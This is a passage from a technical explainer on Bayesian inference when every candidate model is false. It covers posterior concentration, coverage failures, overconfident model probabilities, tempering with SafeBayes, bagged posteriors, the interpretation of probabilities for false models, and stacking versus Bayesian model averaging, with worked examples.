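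One of Shalizi's examples is a series of zeros and ones in which ones always come in blocks of even length. The candidates are Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous symbols. They are all false, because the chance that the next symbol is a one depends on whether the current block's length is odd or even so far, and a block can be longer than any fixed memory. The smallest divergence rate is 0.144 nats per symbol for chains with a memory of one symbol, 0.087 for two and 0.072 for three. Longer memories always come closer, as higher-degree polynomials do with the step function, so there is no closest chain for the posterior to concentrate on.

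Shalizi's conditions for convergence involve both the prior and the process that generated the data. His methods did not seem able to guarantee convergence from the prior alone. An analyst who doesn't know the true process therefore can't fully check the conditions.

### How fast it happens

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, add a rate to Berk's theorem for data with finitely many possible outcomes. They require the prior to give at least some minimum probability to every neighborhood of each distribution it allows, with the minimum depending only on the neighborhood's size. The posterior probability of all distributions whose divergence from the observed frequencies exceeds the smallest possible by more than ε is then at most

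C × exp(−αεt),

where t is the number of observations, α is any number below 1, and C depends on ε, α and the prior. For ε = 0.05 and α close to 1, the exponential factor is about 0.007 after 100 observations and 2 × 10⁻²² after 1,000. The bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even if the process changes over time. If the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior also concentrates exponentially fast around the distributions closest to the true one, except with a probability that itself falls exponentially.

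The bound concerns distributions whose divergence from the truth is near the minimum, and several of these may be far from one another. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a coin that alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, and two candidate models that assign heads probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The two models are equally probable after every even number of tosses, but the 3/4 model is three times as probable as the other after every odd number, however long the series.

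### Why credible intervals lose their coverage

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of a parameter's posterior probability. If the model is true and the sample is large, intervals computed this way also contain the true parameter value in about 95% of repeated samples, a percentage called coverage. When the model is false, the natural target is the pseudo-true value, and the interval's coverage of that value can be much higher or lower than 95%.

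Jewson explains that in large samples the posterior is approximately normal, with variance J⁻¹/n, where J is the curvature of the expected log loss. The posterior centers on the maximum likelihood estimate, which varies between samples with the sandwich variance J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n, where K is the variance of the gradient of the log loss. The two variances are equal if J = K.

When the normal model fixes the variance at 1 but the data have variance 4, the standard deviation of the estimated mean is twice what the posterior implies, so a 95% credible interval contains the pseudo-true mean in only 67% of samples. In the bus example, the waits vary less than the model implies, and the 95% interval for the mean wait contains five minutes in 99.9% of samples. More data narrow both intervals but do not correct their coverage.

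Poor coverage also means that repeated studies contradict each other. If two laboratories had independent data and each interval covered the target 95% of the time, both intervals would cover it, and so overlap, at least 90% of the time. In the normal example they overlap only 83% of the time. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) uses this kind of overlap as its criterion and shows that standard credible sets can fall far below the required level, particularly when the number of parameters grows with the sample size.

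### Two equally wrong coins

Bayesian model probabilities can fail when two false models are equally close to the truth. Van Ommen's *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (2015) gives the example of a fair coin and two models that put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. Each has a KL divergence of 0.223 nats from the truth, so a sensible method should not prefer either.

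Each head is four times as probable under the 0.8 model as under the 0.2 model, and each tail is four times as probable under the 0.2 model. Starting from equal probabilities, the log odds for the 0.8 model are therefore

2 × (heads − tails) bits.

In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 10, so the log odds have a standard deviation of 20 bits. Twenty bits corresponds to odds of about a million to one.

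| Heads in 100 tosses | Odds for the 0.8 model | Its posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 51 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 256 to 1 | 0.996 |
| 55 | about 1 million to 1 | 0.999999 |

In about 37% of samples, the odds favor one model or the other by at least a million to one. They are 16 to 1 or less only in the 24% of samples with 49, 50 or 51 heads.

A larger sample makes this worse. After 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation of the log odds is 200 bits, so the posterior probability of the 0.8 model is almost always near 0 or near 1, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the tosses continue long enough, the favored model will also change, and an analyst who checks at two different times may be nearly certain of a different model each time.

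The posterior can also mislead when two false models are almost equally close to the truth. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 0.8 model is closer than the 0.2 model, so the posterior will eventually concentrate on it. But with 50 tosses, the 0.2 model is at least as probable in about 10% of samples. If the 0.8 model were true, this would happen in about two samples in a million.

Allowing every probability between 0.2 and 0.8 solves the problem for the coin, because the candidates then include the true probability. Van Ommen warns that adding the values between candidates is not enough in general. To learn as fast as with a true model, the analyst needs a convex model. For ordinary regression, this would mean allowing the errors to follow any mixture of normal distributions at each input, which is impractical.

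### Overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues found the same behavior in two influential applications in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020). The first is the Smets-Wouters model, a system of equations for seven macroeconomic time series that central banks usually take as the starting point for models of its type. Smets and Wouters compared a base version with eight variants that fixed some of its parameters. One variant, M3, had a posterior probability of 0.99, the base version had 0.01, and the other seven variants had probabilities near zero.

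Oelrich and colleagues drew 1,000 new data sets by resampling blocks of the original series and recalculated the probabilities for each. Resampling in blocks preserves most of the dependence between neighboring dates. A different variant, M7, had a probability above 0.9 in a large share of the data sets, and the base version did in some others. In 35% of the data sets one model had a probability above 0.99, but these cases were spread over five models. Oelrich and colleagues also note that Smets and Wouters continued their analysis with the base version, even though M3 had a probability of 0.99.

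The second application used brain scans of 25 people to study how three brain regions interact when people hear intelligible speech. The models differed in where the sound first enters this network. The posterior probability that it enters only through the posterior temporal sulcus was 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 people, a substantial share of the resamples conclusively supported a different region. In their 10,000 resamples of the odds between the two regions, very strong support for one or the other was much more common than an inconclusive result.

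If one of the candidates were true and the analyst gave them all equal prior probabilities, a given false candidate would become at least 99 times as probable as the true one in at most 1 sample in 99. Resampling only approximates what new data would show, but if different models win in different resamples, each by a margin this large, the true model is probably not among the candidates.

Oelrich and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for two linear regressions that assume the same noise variance σ². Let σ*² be the true noise variance. Apart from a factor for the prior that is close to 1 when the prior is weak, the variance over samples of the log odds is

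r × S + ½ r² × U, where r = σ*²/σ².

S is the squared difference between the two models' best predictions, summed over the observations and divided by σ². U is the number of coefficients that appear in only one of the two models.

Suppose there are 100 observations, the two models' best predictions differ by half a noise standard deviation at each, and each model has five coefficients unrelated to the other's. Then S is 25 and U is 10. If the assumed noise variance is correct, the log odds have a standard deviation of 5.5 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 240 to 1. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, the standard deviation is 13.4 nats, which corresponds to odds of more than 600,000 to 1.

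The formula does not include the models' distance from the truth, but two models close to the truth must be close to each other, while two poor models can be far apart. Overconfidence is therefore a greater danger when all the candidates are poor. It is also a greater danger with a short list of very different models than with a long list of overlapping ones, such as regressions that differ by one predictor. Oelrich and colleagues suggest adding intermediate models between the candidates where possible.

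### A regression that favors ever larger models

In the examples so far, more data would eventually favor the closest model if there were only one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe an experiment in which even this seems to fail. They generate each observation as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin.
2. If it lands heads, draw x uniformly between −1 and 1, and draw y from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ0².
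3. If it lands tails, set both x and y to exactly 0.

The candidates are polynomials in x of degree 0 to 50, with normal noise of constant variance. The true curve is y = 0, which every candidate contains. The models are wrong only in assuming constant variance, because the real noise is zero for half of the observations. The candidate distribution closest to the truth in KL divergence is the flat line y = 0 with noise variance σ0²/2. It belongs to the smallest model, which has a substantial prior probability.

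The posterior should therefore favor the flat line. Instead, as the sample grew, it moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree, whose curves were far from zero at most inputs. Van Ommen reports that the squared prediction error was about three times the smallest possible until the sample reached about 100. When Grünwald and van Ommen fitted the models only to the noisy half of the data, or changed the experiment so that the noise was constant, the Bayesian method worked very well. So the points lying exactly on the true curve caused the trouble.

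A rough calculation, with BIC in place of the exact Bayesian probabilities, suggests why. Take 100 observations, of which 50 are at the origin. A polynomial that passes through the origin fits those 50 exactly, so it can use all its other coefficients to follow the noise in the remaining 50. As its errors shrink, its estimate of the noise variance falls, and it then gives a higher density to all 100 observations. With p extra coefficients, the total fitted log loss falls by about

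50 log[50/(50 − p)] nats.

Fitting 44 coefficients reduces the loss by 106 nats, which is more than BIC's penalty of 101 nats. If all 100 observations had been noisy, the same coefficients would have reduced the loss by only 29 nats.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report in the longer first version of their paper that AIC, BIC and cross-validation also have serious problems with these data, so the difficulty is not limited to Bayesian methods.

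### Why the theorems did not prevent this

The concentration theorems need stronger conditions for false models than for true ones. Grünwald and van Ommen checked De Blasi and Walker's conditions, which are among the weakest known, and found that their own regression example violates them. They do not prove that the posterior would stay on bad models forever, since a computer can handle only finite lists and samples, but their results with different list lengths strongly suggest that it would if the list of polynomials were infinite. Grünwald and Langford had already proved this kind of failure for a more artificial classification problem.

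A different theorem, by Andrew Barron, did apply. If an analyst predicts each observation by averaging all the candidates, weighted by their current posterior probabilities, the total log loss is not much higher than that of the closest candidate. This holds however false the models are, as long as the prior gives the closest one reasonable weight. The theorem seems to contradict the experiment, because a method with low log loss should not rely on bad curves.

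This happens because an average of models can be closer to the truth than any of them. In the coin example, an equal average of 0.2 and 0.8 gives heads its true probability of 0.5, although each model is 0.223 nats from the truth. In the regression, the high-degree curves all pass near the origin but disagree elsewhere, so their average is a narrow distribution at x = 0, where the real data have no noise, and a wider one at other inputs. No single candidate can do this, because each assumes the same noise everywhere.

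At a sample size of about 90, the averaged prediction had a total log loss about 30 nats lower than that of the closest member. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss means a shorter code for the data. If the model and prior were right, the averaged prediction would have at most an e⁻³⁰ chance, or about 1 in 10 trillion, of beating a distribution drawn from the prior by that much.

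As van Ommen says, someone who only wants predictions with a low log loss should use the ordinary Bayesian average. But the posterior probabilities will badly mislead someone who wants to choose a single model or learn the shape of the curve.

An analyst can check real data for this problem by comparing, at each observation, the log loss of the averaged prediction with the average log loss of the separate distributions in the posterior. Van Ommen calls the difference the mixability gap. It is 0.223 nats for an equal average of the two coin models. Under some simplifying conditions, van Ommen proves that a Bayesian who trusts the model expects this gap to shrink about as fast as (log n)/n, so a large total over the sample is strong evidence of misspecification.

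### Tempering the likelihood

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight. In place of the likelihood, which is the probability a distribution gives to the data, they use the likelihood raised to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

At η = 1 this is Bayes' theorem, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. At η = 0.4, ten observations count as four. In the rough calculation above, this value reduces the advantage of 44 useless coefficients from 106 nats to 42, well below the penalty.

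The right η depends on the true distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen choose it with a method called SafeBayes:

1. For each value of η on a grid, go through the observations in order.
2. Before each one, calculate the tempered posterior from the earlier observations.
3. Record the average log loss, on the new observation, of distributions drawn from that posterior.
4. Choose the η with the lowest total.

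Step 3 uses the loss of individual distributions because, in expectation, none of them can have a lower loss than the closest member. Using the loss of the averaged prediction would reward hypercompression. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods also failed, because it did not restrain the large models nearly enough.

For 100 observations from the regression experiment, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. In the other experiments, it was much better than the standard method when the model was false and hardly worse when it was true. The effect was smaller, but still present, when the easy points had a little noise or the true curve was not flat. Grünwald and van Ommen cite work by De Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better on several real data sets. They say in their supplementary material that tempering cannot solve some other problems with false models.

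Tempering can also correct credible intervals. For the normal model with a fixed variance of 1 and data with variance 4, η = 1/4 gives the posterior the right width. The exponential model of bus waits would need η = 3, which counts each observation three times. Different parameters may need different values of η, and Jewson notes that a single value cannot in general correct them all. Other methods choose η so that the intervals have the right coverage under repeated sampling, or so that the posterior matches the results of a bootstrap.

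Tempering helps less when two models are tied. With η = 0.4, the log odds between the two coin models after 100 tosses have a standard deviation of 8 bits instead of 20. One standard deviation still corresponds to odds of 256 to 1, which is far too strong for a tie, and the standard deviation still grows with the sample size.

### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, address ties between models more directly. Their method, BayesBag, draws many resamples of the data with replacement, calculates the posterior model probabilities for each, and averages them. A model's averaged probability is near 1 only if its probability is near 1 in almost all the resamples.

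If 100 tosses of the coin come up 55 heads, the ordinary posterior probability of the 0.8 model is 0.999999. Resamples of 100 tosses from these data average 55 heads with a standard deviation of about five, so some contain more tails than heads. Averaging the posterior probability over the resamples gives a bagged probability of 0.84. With the 0.4 and 0.7 models and 50 heads, bagging lowers the probability of the 0.4 model from 0.999 to about 0.85. This is close to the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 1.07, the value for the same data of Vuong's statistic, which is designed for comparing models that may both be false.

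In a tie, the bagged probability is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 over repeated samples rather than staying near 0.5, so about one sample in ten gives a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05. That is much better than near certainty in most samples, but a single bagged probability of 0.95 is not strong evidence.

Huggins and Miller tested the method on choosing predictors in linear regression and on reconstructing evolutionary trees, and found it more stable than the standard method. An analyst can run existing software on each resample, so the main extra requirement is computing time.

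For parameters, *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* recommends the same averaging and finds that the credible sets usually overlap as often as they should. In the normal example, the bagged posterior's variance is the ordinary posterior's variance, 1/n, plus the variance between resamples, 4/n. A 95% interval then covers the pseudo-true mean in 97% of samples instead of 67%. If the model were true, the intervals would be about 40% wider than necessary and cover the mean in more than 99% of samples.

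### What the probability of a false model can mean

Even a stable probability needs an interpretation. If an analyst knows that a model is false, the axioms of probability require its probability to be zero. Bayesians still routinely give such models positive probabilities, because a model with a prior probability of zero keeps it whatever the data show. Bernardo and Smith rejected these positive probabilities, but several philosophers have tried to interpret them.

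#### The probability of being closest to the truth

Olav Vassend, in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), proposes that a hypothesis's probability can be interpreted as the probability that it is the closest to the truth among those considered. He calls these verisimilitude probabilities, after the philosophical term for closeness to the truth. They can add up to one even when every hypothesis is false, because one of them can still be the closest.

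Vassend attaches the new kind of probability to the hypothesis itself. Applying ordinary probability to the statement "this hypothesis is the best one" might seem simpler, but Vassend objects that such a statement implies no probability for the data, which leaves Bayes' theorem without a likelihood. For example, the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 30% of the time implies a probability for any series of tosses, but the statement that 30% is the best available value does not.

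Vassend argues that the right measure of closeness depends on the purpose. In one example, straight-line models predict a storm's maximum wind speed from its lowest air pressure, although the true relationship is known not to be a line. An engineer designing a structure to withstand the wind cares most about the largest error over the range of pressures. If the engineer knows that wind speed responds only weakly to pressure, some steep lines cannot be the closest and should have a probability of zero. If the engineer cared instead about the smallest error anywhere in the range, any line that crossed the true curve would be perfect by that measure, and steep lines would deserve more probability. Vassend concludes that purposes legitimately affect the probabilities themselves, not only the decisions an analyst bases on them.

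When every candidate is false, a model's probability can still be interpreted as the probability that it is the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence, but Bayes' theorem does not generally produce that probability. If one model puts a coin's chance of heads at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.2, the first is closer to the truth exactly when the real chance is above one half. Someone who starts with a uniform prior on the real chance and sees 55 heads in 100 tosses should assign a probability of about 0.84 to its being above one half. Bayes' theorem applied to the two models, with equal prior probabilities, gives the first model a probability of 0.999999. The bagged posterior, which averages the models' posterior probabilities over resampled sets of tosses, also gives about 0.84, because resampling approximates the uncertainty about the real coin.

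The standard arguments for updating by Bayes' theorem assume the standard meaning of probability, so a new meaning may sometimes justify a different method of updating. Vassend mentions this possibility without developing it.

#### The probability on a false supposition

The second interpretation is counterfactual and takes the probability of a hypothesis to be the probability it would have if one of the candidate hypotheses were true. Vassend credits the idea to Jan Sprenger and makes it precise with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which evaluates a false supposition in the possible world most similar to ours where it is true. The probability of a hypothesis is then the probability that it is true in the most similar world where some candidate is true.

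Vassend argues that this is equivalent to the first interpretation, because any ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth gives a ranking of worlds by similarity to ours, and vice versa. Asking which hypothesis is closest to the truth is therefore the same as asking which is true in the closest suitable world. Ilkka Niiniluoto replied in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2021) that this intuition is basically correct but the technical details need elaboration and correction. Niiniluoto refers readers to an earlier book, *Truthlikeness*, for tools to combine the two kinds of probability.

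Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, gives a version that does not require a ranking of worlds. It starts from three claims that cannot all be true:

1. A model's positive probability is someone's degree of belief that it is true.
2. The model belongs to a set of candidates under study.
3. The whole set is a strong idealization, and probably or certainly false.

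Sprenger rejects the first, arguing that every probability in a Bayesian analysis is a degree of belief on the supposition that one of the candidates describes the system correctly. Under that supposition, the chance of any data given a hypothesis is fixed, so everyone should agree about the likelihoods. The prior probabilities are not fixed in the same way, and Sprenger allows different methods of choosing them, including Vassend's.

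On this interpretation, the million-to-one odds for the 0.8 coin model are correct, because 55 heads in 100 tosses would be overwhelming evidence for 0.8 if one of the two models had to be true. But neither is true, and the evidence about the real coin is not that strong. Sprenger regards the two proposals as compatible, but they can give very different answers. Here the probability of the 0.8 model is almost 1 conditional on the false supposition, while the probability that it is the closer model is only 0.84.

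#### A compromise between fit and prior

A third interpretation avoids the truth of models altogether. Jewson reviews a result by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, who define the posterior as the solution to an optimization problem. Among all ways of distributing weight over the parameter values, it minimizes

(average total log loss on the data) + (KL divergence from the weights to the prior).

The minimum is the distribution that Bayes' theorem gives. The weights are a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior, without anyone having to believe that any parameter value is true. This justifies the calculation for someone who accepts the two terms and their relative size, but it does not make the weights reliable as probabilities. Tempering multiplies the data-fit term by η, and the formula does not determine the right η.

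### When the best candidate is still bad

Under any of these interpretations, a model can have a probability near 1 and still be a poor basis for action, because the probabilities only compare the candidates with one another. A gambler who trusts the posterior after 55 heads puts 80% of her money on heads and 20% on tails. If the bookmaker pays 2 for 1 on both sides, she loses at a rate of 0.32 bits per toss, which halves her money about every three tosses. If she ignored both models and split her money equally between heads and tails, she would lose nothing.

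The same applies to a model that is the closest. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the KL-closest distribution has the right curve and the right average noise variance, but it gives every input the same variance, σ0²/2. The true variance is zero for the half of the observations at x = 0 and σ0² for the rest. Safety margins based on this distribution would be about 30% too narrow away from x = 0.

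Sprenger accepts this limit. A prediction from a set of models is a weighted average of its members' predictions, and how far to trust it depends on how well the set captures the important causes. Sprenger compares the analyst to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path without air resistance and then has to correct the answer from experience. The correction comes from outside the model, and Sprenger offers no general rule for making it.

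An analyst can at least test whether a correction is necessary by comparing the winner's log loss on new data with that of a simple baseline and of a much more flexible model. This shows whether the winner predicts well or only better than its rivals. For the coin, a baseline that gives heads a probability of 0.5 would beat both candidates by 0.223 nats per toss on average, and 100 tosses would usually be enough to show the difference.

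## Combining the models instead of choosing one

An analyst who wants a small KL divergence can take a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities instead of picking one candidate. The average is also a distribution, and it can be closer to the truth than any of the candidates. For example, an equal mixture of the models that give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.8 matches a fair coin exactly.

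### When a mixture is closer than its best member

Let q1 be the candidate closest to the truth. Replacing it with a mixture that gives q1 a weight of 1 − w and another candidate q2 a small weight w changes the average log loss by about

−w × ( E[q2(X)/q1(X)] − 1 ),

where E is the average under p0. The mixture therefore improves on q1 if the average ratio is above 1. If no candidate has an average ratio above 1, the best mixture is q1 alone.

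With a fair coin and the 0.4 and 0.7 models, the ratio is 0.5 × 0.7/0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.6, or 1.125, so mixing helps. The best weights are 2/3 on the 0.4 model and 1/3 on the 0.7 model, which give heads a probability of exactly 0.5. If the coin landed heads 30% of the time, the ratio would be 0.875, and any weight on the 0.7 model would make the fit worse, because both models overstate the chance of heads.

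Mixing thus helps when the candidates make different errors. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reports the same pattern in practice, with better performance the more the combined models differ. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, gives a lower bound on the gain. Suppose that, whatever the outcome, the best of K models for that outcome beats the others by at least L nats, and that no model is best in more than a share ρ of cases. The best mixture then gains at least

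L(1 − ρ) − log K

nats per observation over the best single model. For the 0.2 and 0.8 coins the bound is zero, so it reveals nothing about the real gain of 0.223. If the models gave heads probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the bound would be 1.60 nats and the real gain 1.61.

### Why Bayesian model averaging misses the mixture

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) also predicts with a weighted average of the candidates, using their posterior probabilities as weights. But it assumes that exactly one of them generated all the data and that the analyst does not yet know which.

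For 100 tosses with 50 heads, BMA with equal prior probabilities gives the sequence the average of its probabilities under the 0.2 and 0.8 models. A mixture that combines the models afresh at each toss gives the same sequence about five billion times as much probability. BMA does not include that mixture among its hypotheses, so the data cannot shift weight to it. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, nearly all the weight is on the 0.8 model, so BMA puts the probability of heads at almost exactly 0.8.

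*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) describes BMA as "soft model selection". In its example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each candidate model classifies points by one circle. An equal vote among the three is always right. BMA becomes less accurate as the training data grow, because its weight moves to the circle that fits slightly better than the others. Minka notes that this would happen even if two circles had error rates of 20% and 19.99%. The same problem occurs in regression, where BMA converges to one of two candidate curves even when the true curve is a weighted average of them, according to *Minimax Optimal Bayesian Aggregation* (2014).

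Before the posterior concentrates, BMA can gain from mixing models, as it did in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, where the posterior spread its weight over many curves. The weights also depend on the priors for the parameters. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. Widening its normal prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 100 hardly changes the fitted model but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10.

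### Stacking predictive distributions

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the mixture itself predicts. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for combining point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole distributions. With log loss, it works as follows:

1. Record the leave-one-out density that each model k gives to each observation i, in a table with n rows and K columns.
2. Find the weights w1, …, wK that maximize

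   Σi log( Σk wk × density of observation i under model k ),

   where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Statisticians call the set of such weights the simplex.
3. Refit every model to all the data and predict with the weighted average of their distributions.

Using leave-one-out densities in step 1 prevents a flexible model from gaining weight by overfitting. Yao and colleagues compute them with the reweighted form of leave-one-out, which avoids most of the refitting. Step 2 maximizes a concave function, so any local maximum that a standard optimizer finds is also the global maximum.

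The target is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the mixture,

D( p0 || Σk wk pk ),

where pk is the predictive distribution of model k after fitting. The truth comes first, as elsewhere in model selection. Yao and colleagues cite a proof by Le and Clarke that, under mild conditions, the leave-one-out score of a given mixture converges to its expected score on new data.

The two coin models have no parameters to fit, so their leave-one-out densities are their stated probabilities. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, stacking gives the 0.8 model a weight of 0.58, which makes the mixture's probability of heads 0.55. The KL divergence from the fair coin to the mixture is 0.005 nats.

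The remaining 0.005 is the estimation error of the weight. The mixture is linear in its weights, so the second derivative of the log loss is the square of the first derivative, and J equals K even when no mixture is true. If the candidates themselves are fixed, the earlier formula for estimation error, tr(J⁻¹K)/2n, therefore gives an error of about 1/(2n) nats for each freely estimated weight in large samples.

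Stacking can give the larger weight to the model that is further from the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the candidates give heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.99. The best mixture gives the 0.99 model a weight of 0.58, although its divergence from the truth is 0.78 nats and the other model's is 0.34. The 0.99 model predicts heads better but gives tails a probability of only 0.01. Because the weights don't rank the models by quality, *Bayesian Aggregation* advises against using them to select a model, and against dropping models because their weights are small.

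### The experiments of Yao and colleagues

In their first experiment, Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates were normal distributions with variance 1 and whole-number means from 1 to 8. BMA converges to the candidate with mean 3, which has a divergence of 0.08 nats. The best mixture puts about 0.6 of the weight on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4, and its divergence is about 0.011 nats. The divergence can't reach zero, because any mixture of different candidates has a variance above 1.

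They repeated this 500 times at sample sizes from 3 to 200 and scored each method on 200 new observations. Stacking had a higher average log score than BMA except at extremely small sample sizes. This agrees with the loss of 1/(2n) nats from estimating a weight, which falls below the possible gain of 0.069 nats at about seven observations.

They then fixed the sample size at 15 and added extra copies of the candidate with mean 4. Stacking's predictions did not change, but BMA's got worse. If the 15 observations average 3.4, mean 3 has about 82% of the posterior probability before any copies are added. With the same data, ten copies of mean 4 together have about 69% if every candidate, including each copy, has the same prior probability.

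The next two experiments used linear regression with 15 predictors, which together explained four-fifths of the variance in the outcome. Yao and colleagues compared seven methods on samples of 5 to 200 observations, with 100 repetitions.

- **One predictor per candidate.** All 15 candidates were false. Stacking had the best average log score, even in small samples. BMA always did better than selecting one model, but this advantage vanished as its weight concentrated.
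- **The first k predictors in candidate k.** The largest candidate was true. With large samples, most methods put all their weight on it. BMA and selection by Bayesian evidence did not, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the priors on the coefficients. Stacking was unstable in extremely small samples.

The instability comes from the leave-one-out estimates, which Yao and colleagues found were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

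The first regression experiment also shows the limits of stacking. In the true model, the effects of all 15 predictors add up, whereas a mixture treats each outcome as if it came from a regression on one of them. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) raises this limitation too. No weighting of the 15 small regressions can represent the truth, although a single regression with all 15 predictors can.

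Stacking was also compared with a mixture model, which estimates the weights and the models' parameters together. The data came from a regression on three predictors, each candidate model used one of them, and the samples had 4 to 50 observations. The mixture model took about 30 times as long to run as stacking and predicted worse in every setting.

Yao and colleagues also applied stacking to 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic. Eight logistic models predicted whether a household would switch to another well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level, but it gave 0.09 to the plain logistic model, even though that model is a special case of the flexible one. The flexible curve for distance implied that, at very short distances, households became less likely to switch as the safe well got closer.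 Including the plain model reduced this implausible dip.

### Small samples and equal weights

A common alternative is to give each model a weight proportional to exp(−estimated total log loss on new data). When the estimate comes from AIC, these are called Akaike weights. They are easy to compute but, like BMA weights, they concentrate on one model as the sample grows. A gap of 0.01 nats per observation between two models gives odds of 1.1 to 1 with 10 observations and about 22,000 to 1 with 1,000.

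Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, proposes a compromise. It first gives each model a starting weight, which is lower for models that overfit more. It then chooses the final weights to minimize

(KL divergence from the final weights to the starting weights) − (mixture's total log score on the fitted data).

In small samples the starting weights strongly influence the result. As the sample grows, the second term dominates and the result approaches that of stacking.

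Vassend tested the methods on simulated regressions with 10 to 200 observations and ten candidate models, each with one to five predictors chosen at random from 20. Across 1,000 repetitions, stacking did substantially worse than the other two methods in very small samples. In larger samples, stacking and the new method did equally well, and both did better than exponential weights. The new method's weights also varied least from sample to sample.

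Vassend then combined six machine learning models on twelve real data sets. The table gives the average log loss on held-out data for four of the data sets and the mean over all twelve.

| Data set | Observations | Vassend's method | Stacking | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| German credit | 999 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.495 |
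| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Mean of all twelve | | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.344 |

Most of these differences are small. Economic forecasters have long known that estimated weights often do no better than equal ones, and call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work, reports that the possible gain from optimal weights is often too small to offset the error in estimating them.

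Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that real gains are hard to detect. They simulated a time series and combined two forecasting models, each of which used one of the two relevant past values. When the best weight on the first model was 0.25, a test of equal weights against estimated ones detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000, under both log loss and squared error. They propose estimating the models and the weights in one step. The mixture model in Yao and colleagues' comparison was estimated this way and predicted poorly, but those samples had at most 50 observations.

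A single set of weights may also be too crude if one model is better for some inputs and another for others. Hierarchical stacking lets the weights vary with the inputs and uses a prior to keep them from varying too much. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) uses this method to combine three models whose relative accuracy may depend on the type of star.

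### Stacking models that a language model writes

Language models can now write the candidate models. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, asked one to write many statistical programs from a plain-language description of a problem, then averaged them by BMA. In several problems, one to three programs received almost all the weight. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replaced BMA with a form of stacking that penalizes weights far from BMA's. They generated 250 programs for each of three hazards (hurricanes, floods and wildfires) to predict counties' losses. For every hazard, BMA gave one program a weight of at least 0.998, while stacking divided the weight between two or three. The two methods predicted about equally well, but with only 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing, the comparison could detect only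 large differences.

Automatic generation also produces the same model in different forms. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, found that two programs for an identical model could receive weights that differed by a factor of 6.1, or 1.9 with Domke's own procedure. The weights rely on a lower bound for the probability of the data, and the tightness of that bound depends on how the program is written. Xu notes that leave-one-out criteria avoid this problem, but Bhide and colleagues approximate the leave-one-out densities with a similar bound, so their weights may still depend on how a program is written.

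### When to combine

Combining models makes their coefficients harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues averaged 48 regressions on US Senate voting data with 94 observations. One measure of the match between voters' and candidates' views had a coefficient of 7.95 in the full regression and 2.56 in the stacked average. The averaged coefficient is hard to interpret as an effect because it combines regressions that omit the measure, where its coefficient is zero, with others that adjust for different variables.

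Near-duplicate models do little harm to stacking's predictions, but the data cannot determine how to divide weight between two models that predict the same thing. Bayesian model averaging and exponential weights need a correction, such as lower prior probabilities for similar models.

A forecaster can often accept these drawbacks. EPA's assessor can too if only the benchmark dose matters, because the weighted average of several dose-response curves is still a curve from which the assessor can read a dose. A scientist who wants to estimate a physical constant or explain a mechanism needs a single model whose parameters have a stable meaning. So does anyone who must publish a simple formula for others to use.

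The analyst should first try to build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, such as a coin with an adjustable probability of heads or a regression with all the predictors. Yao and colleagues prefer this to combining models when it is feasible. If it isn't and the purpose is prediction, the analyst should stack a short list of good but different models. With fewer than about five observations per parameter, equal weights or Vassend's method are safer than stacking.

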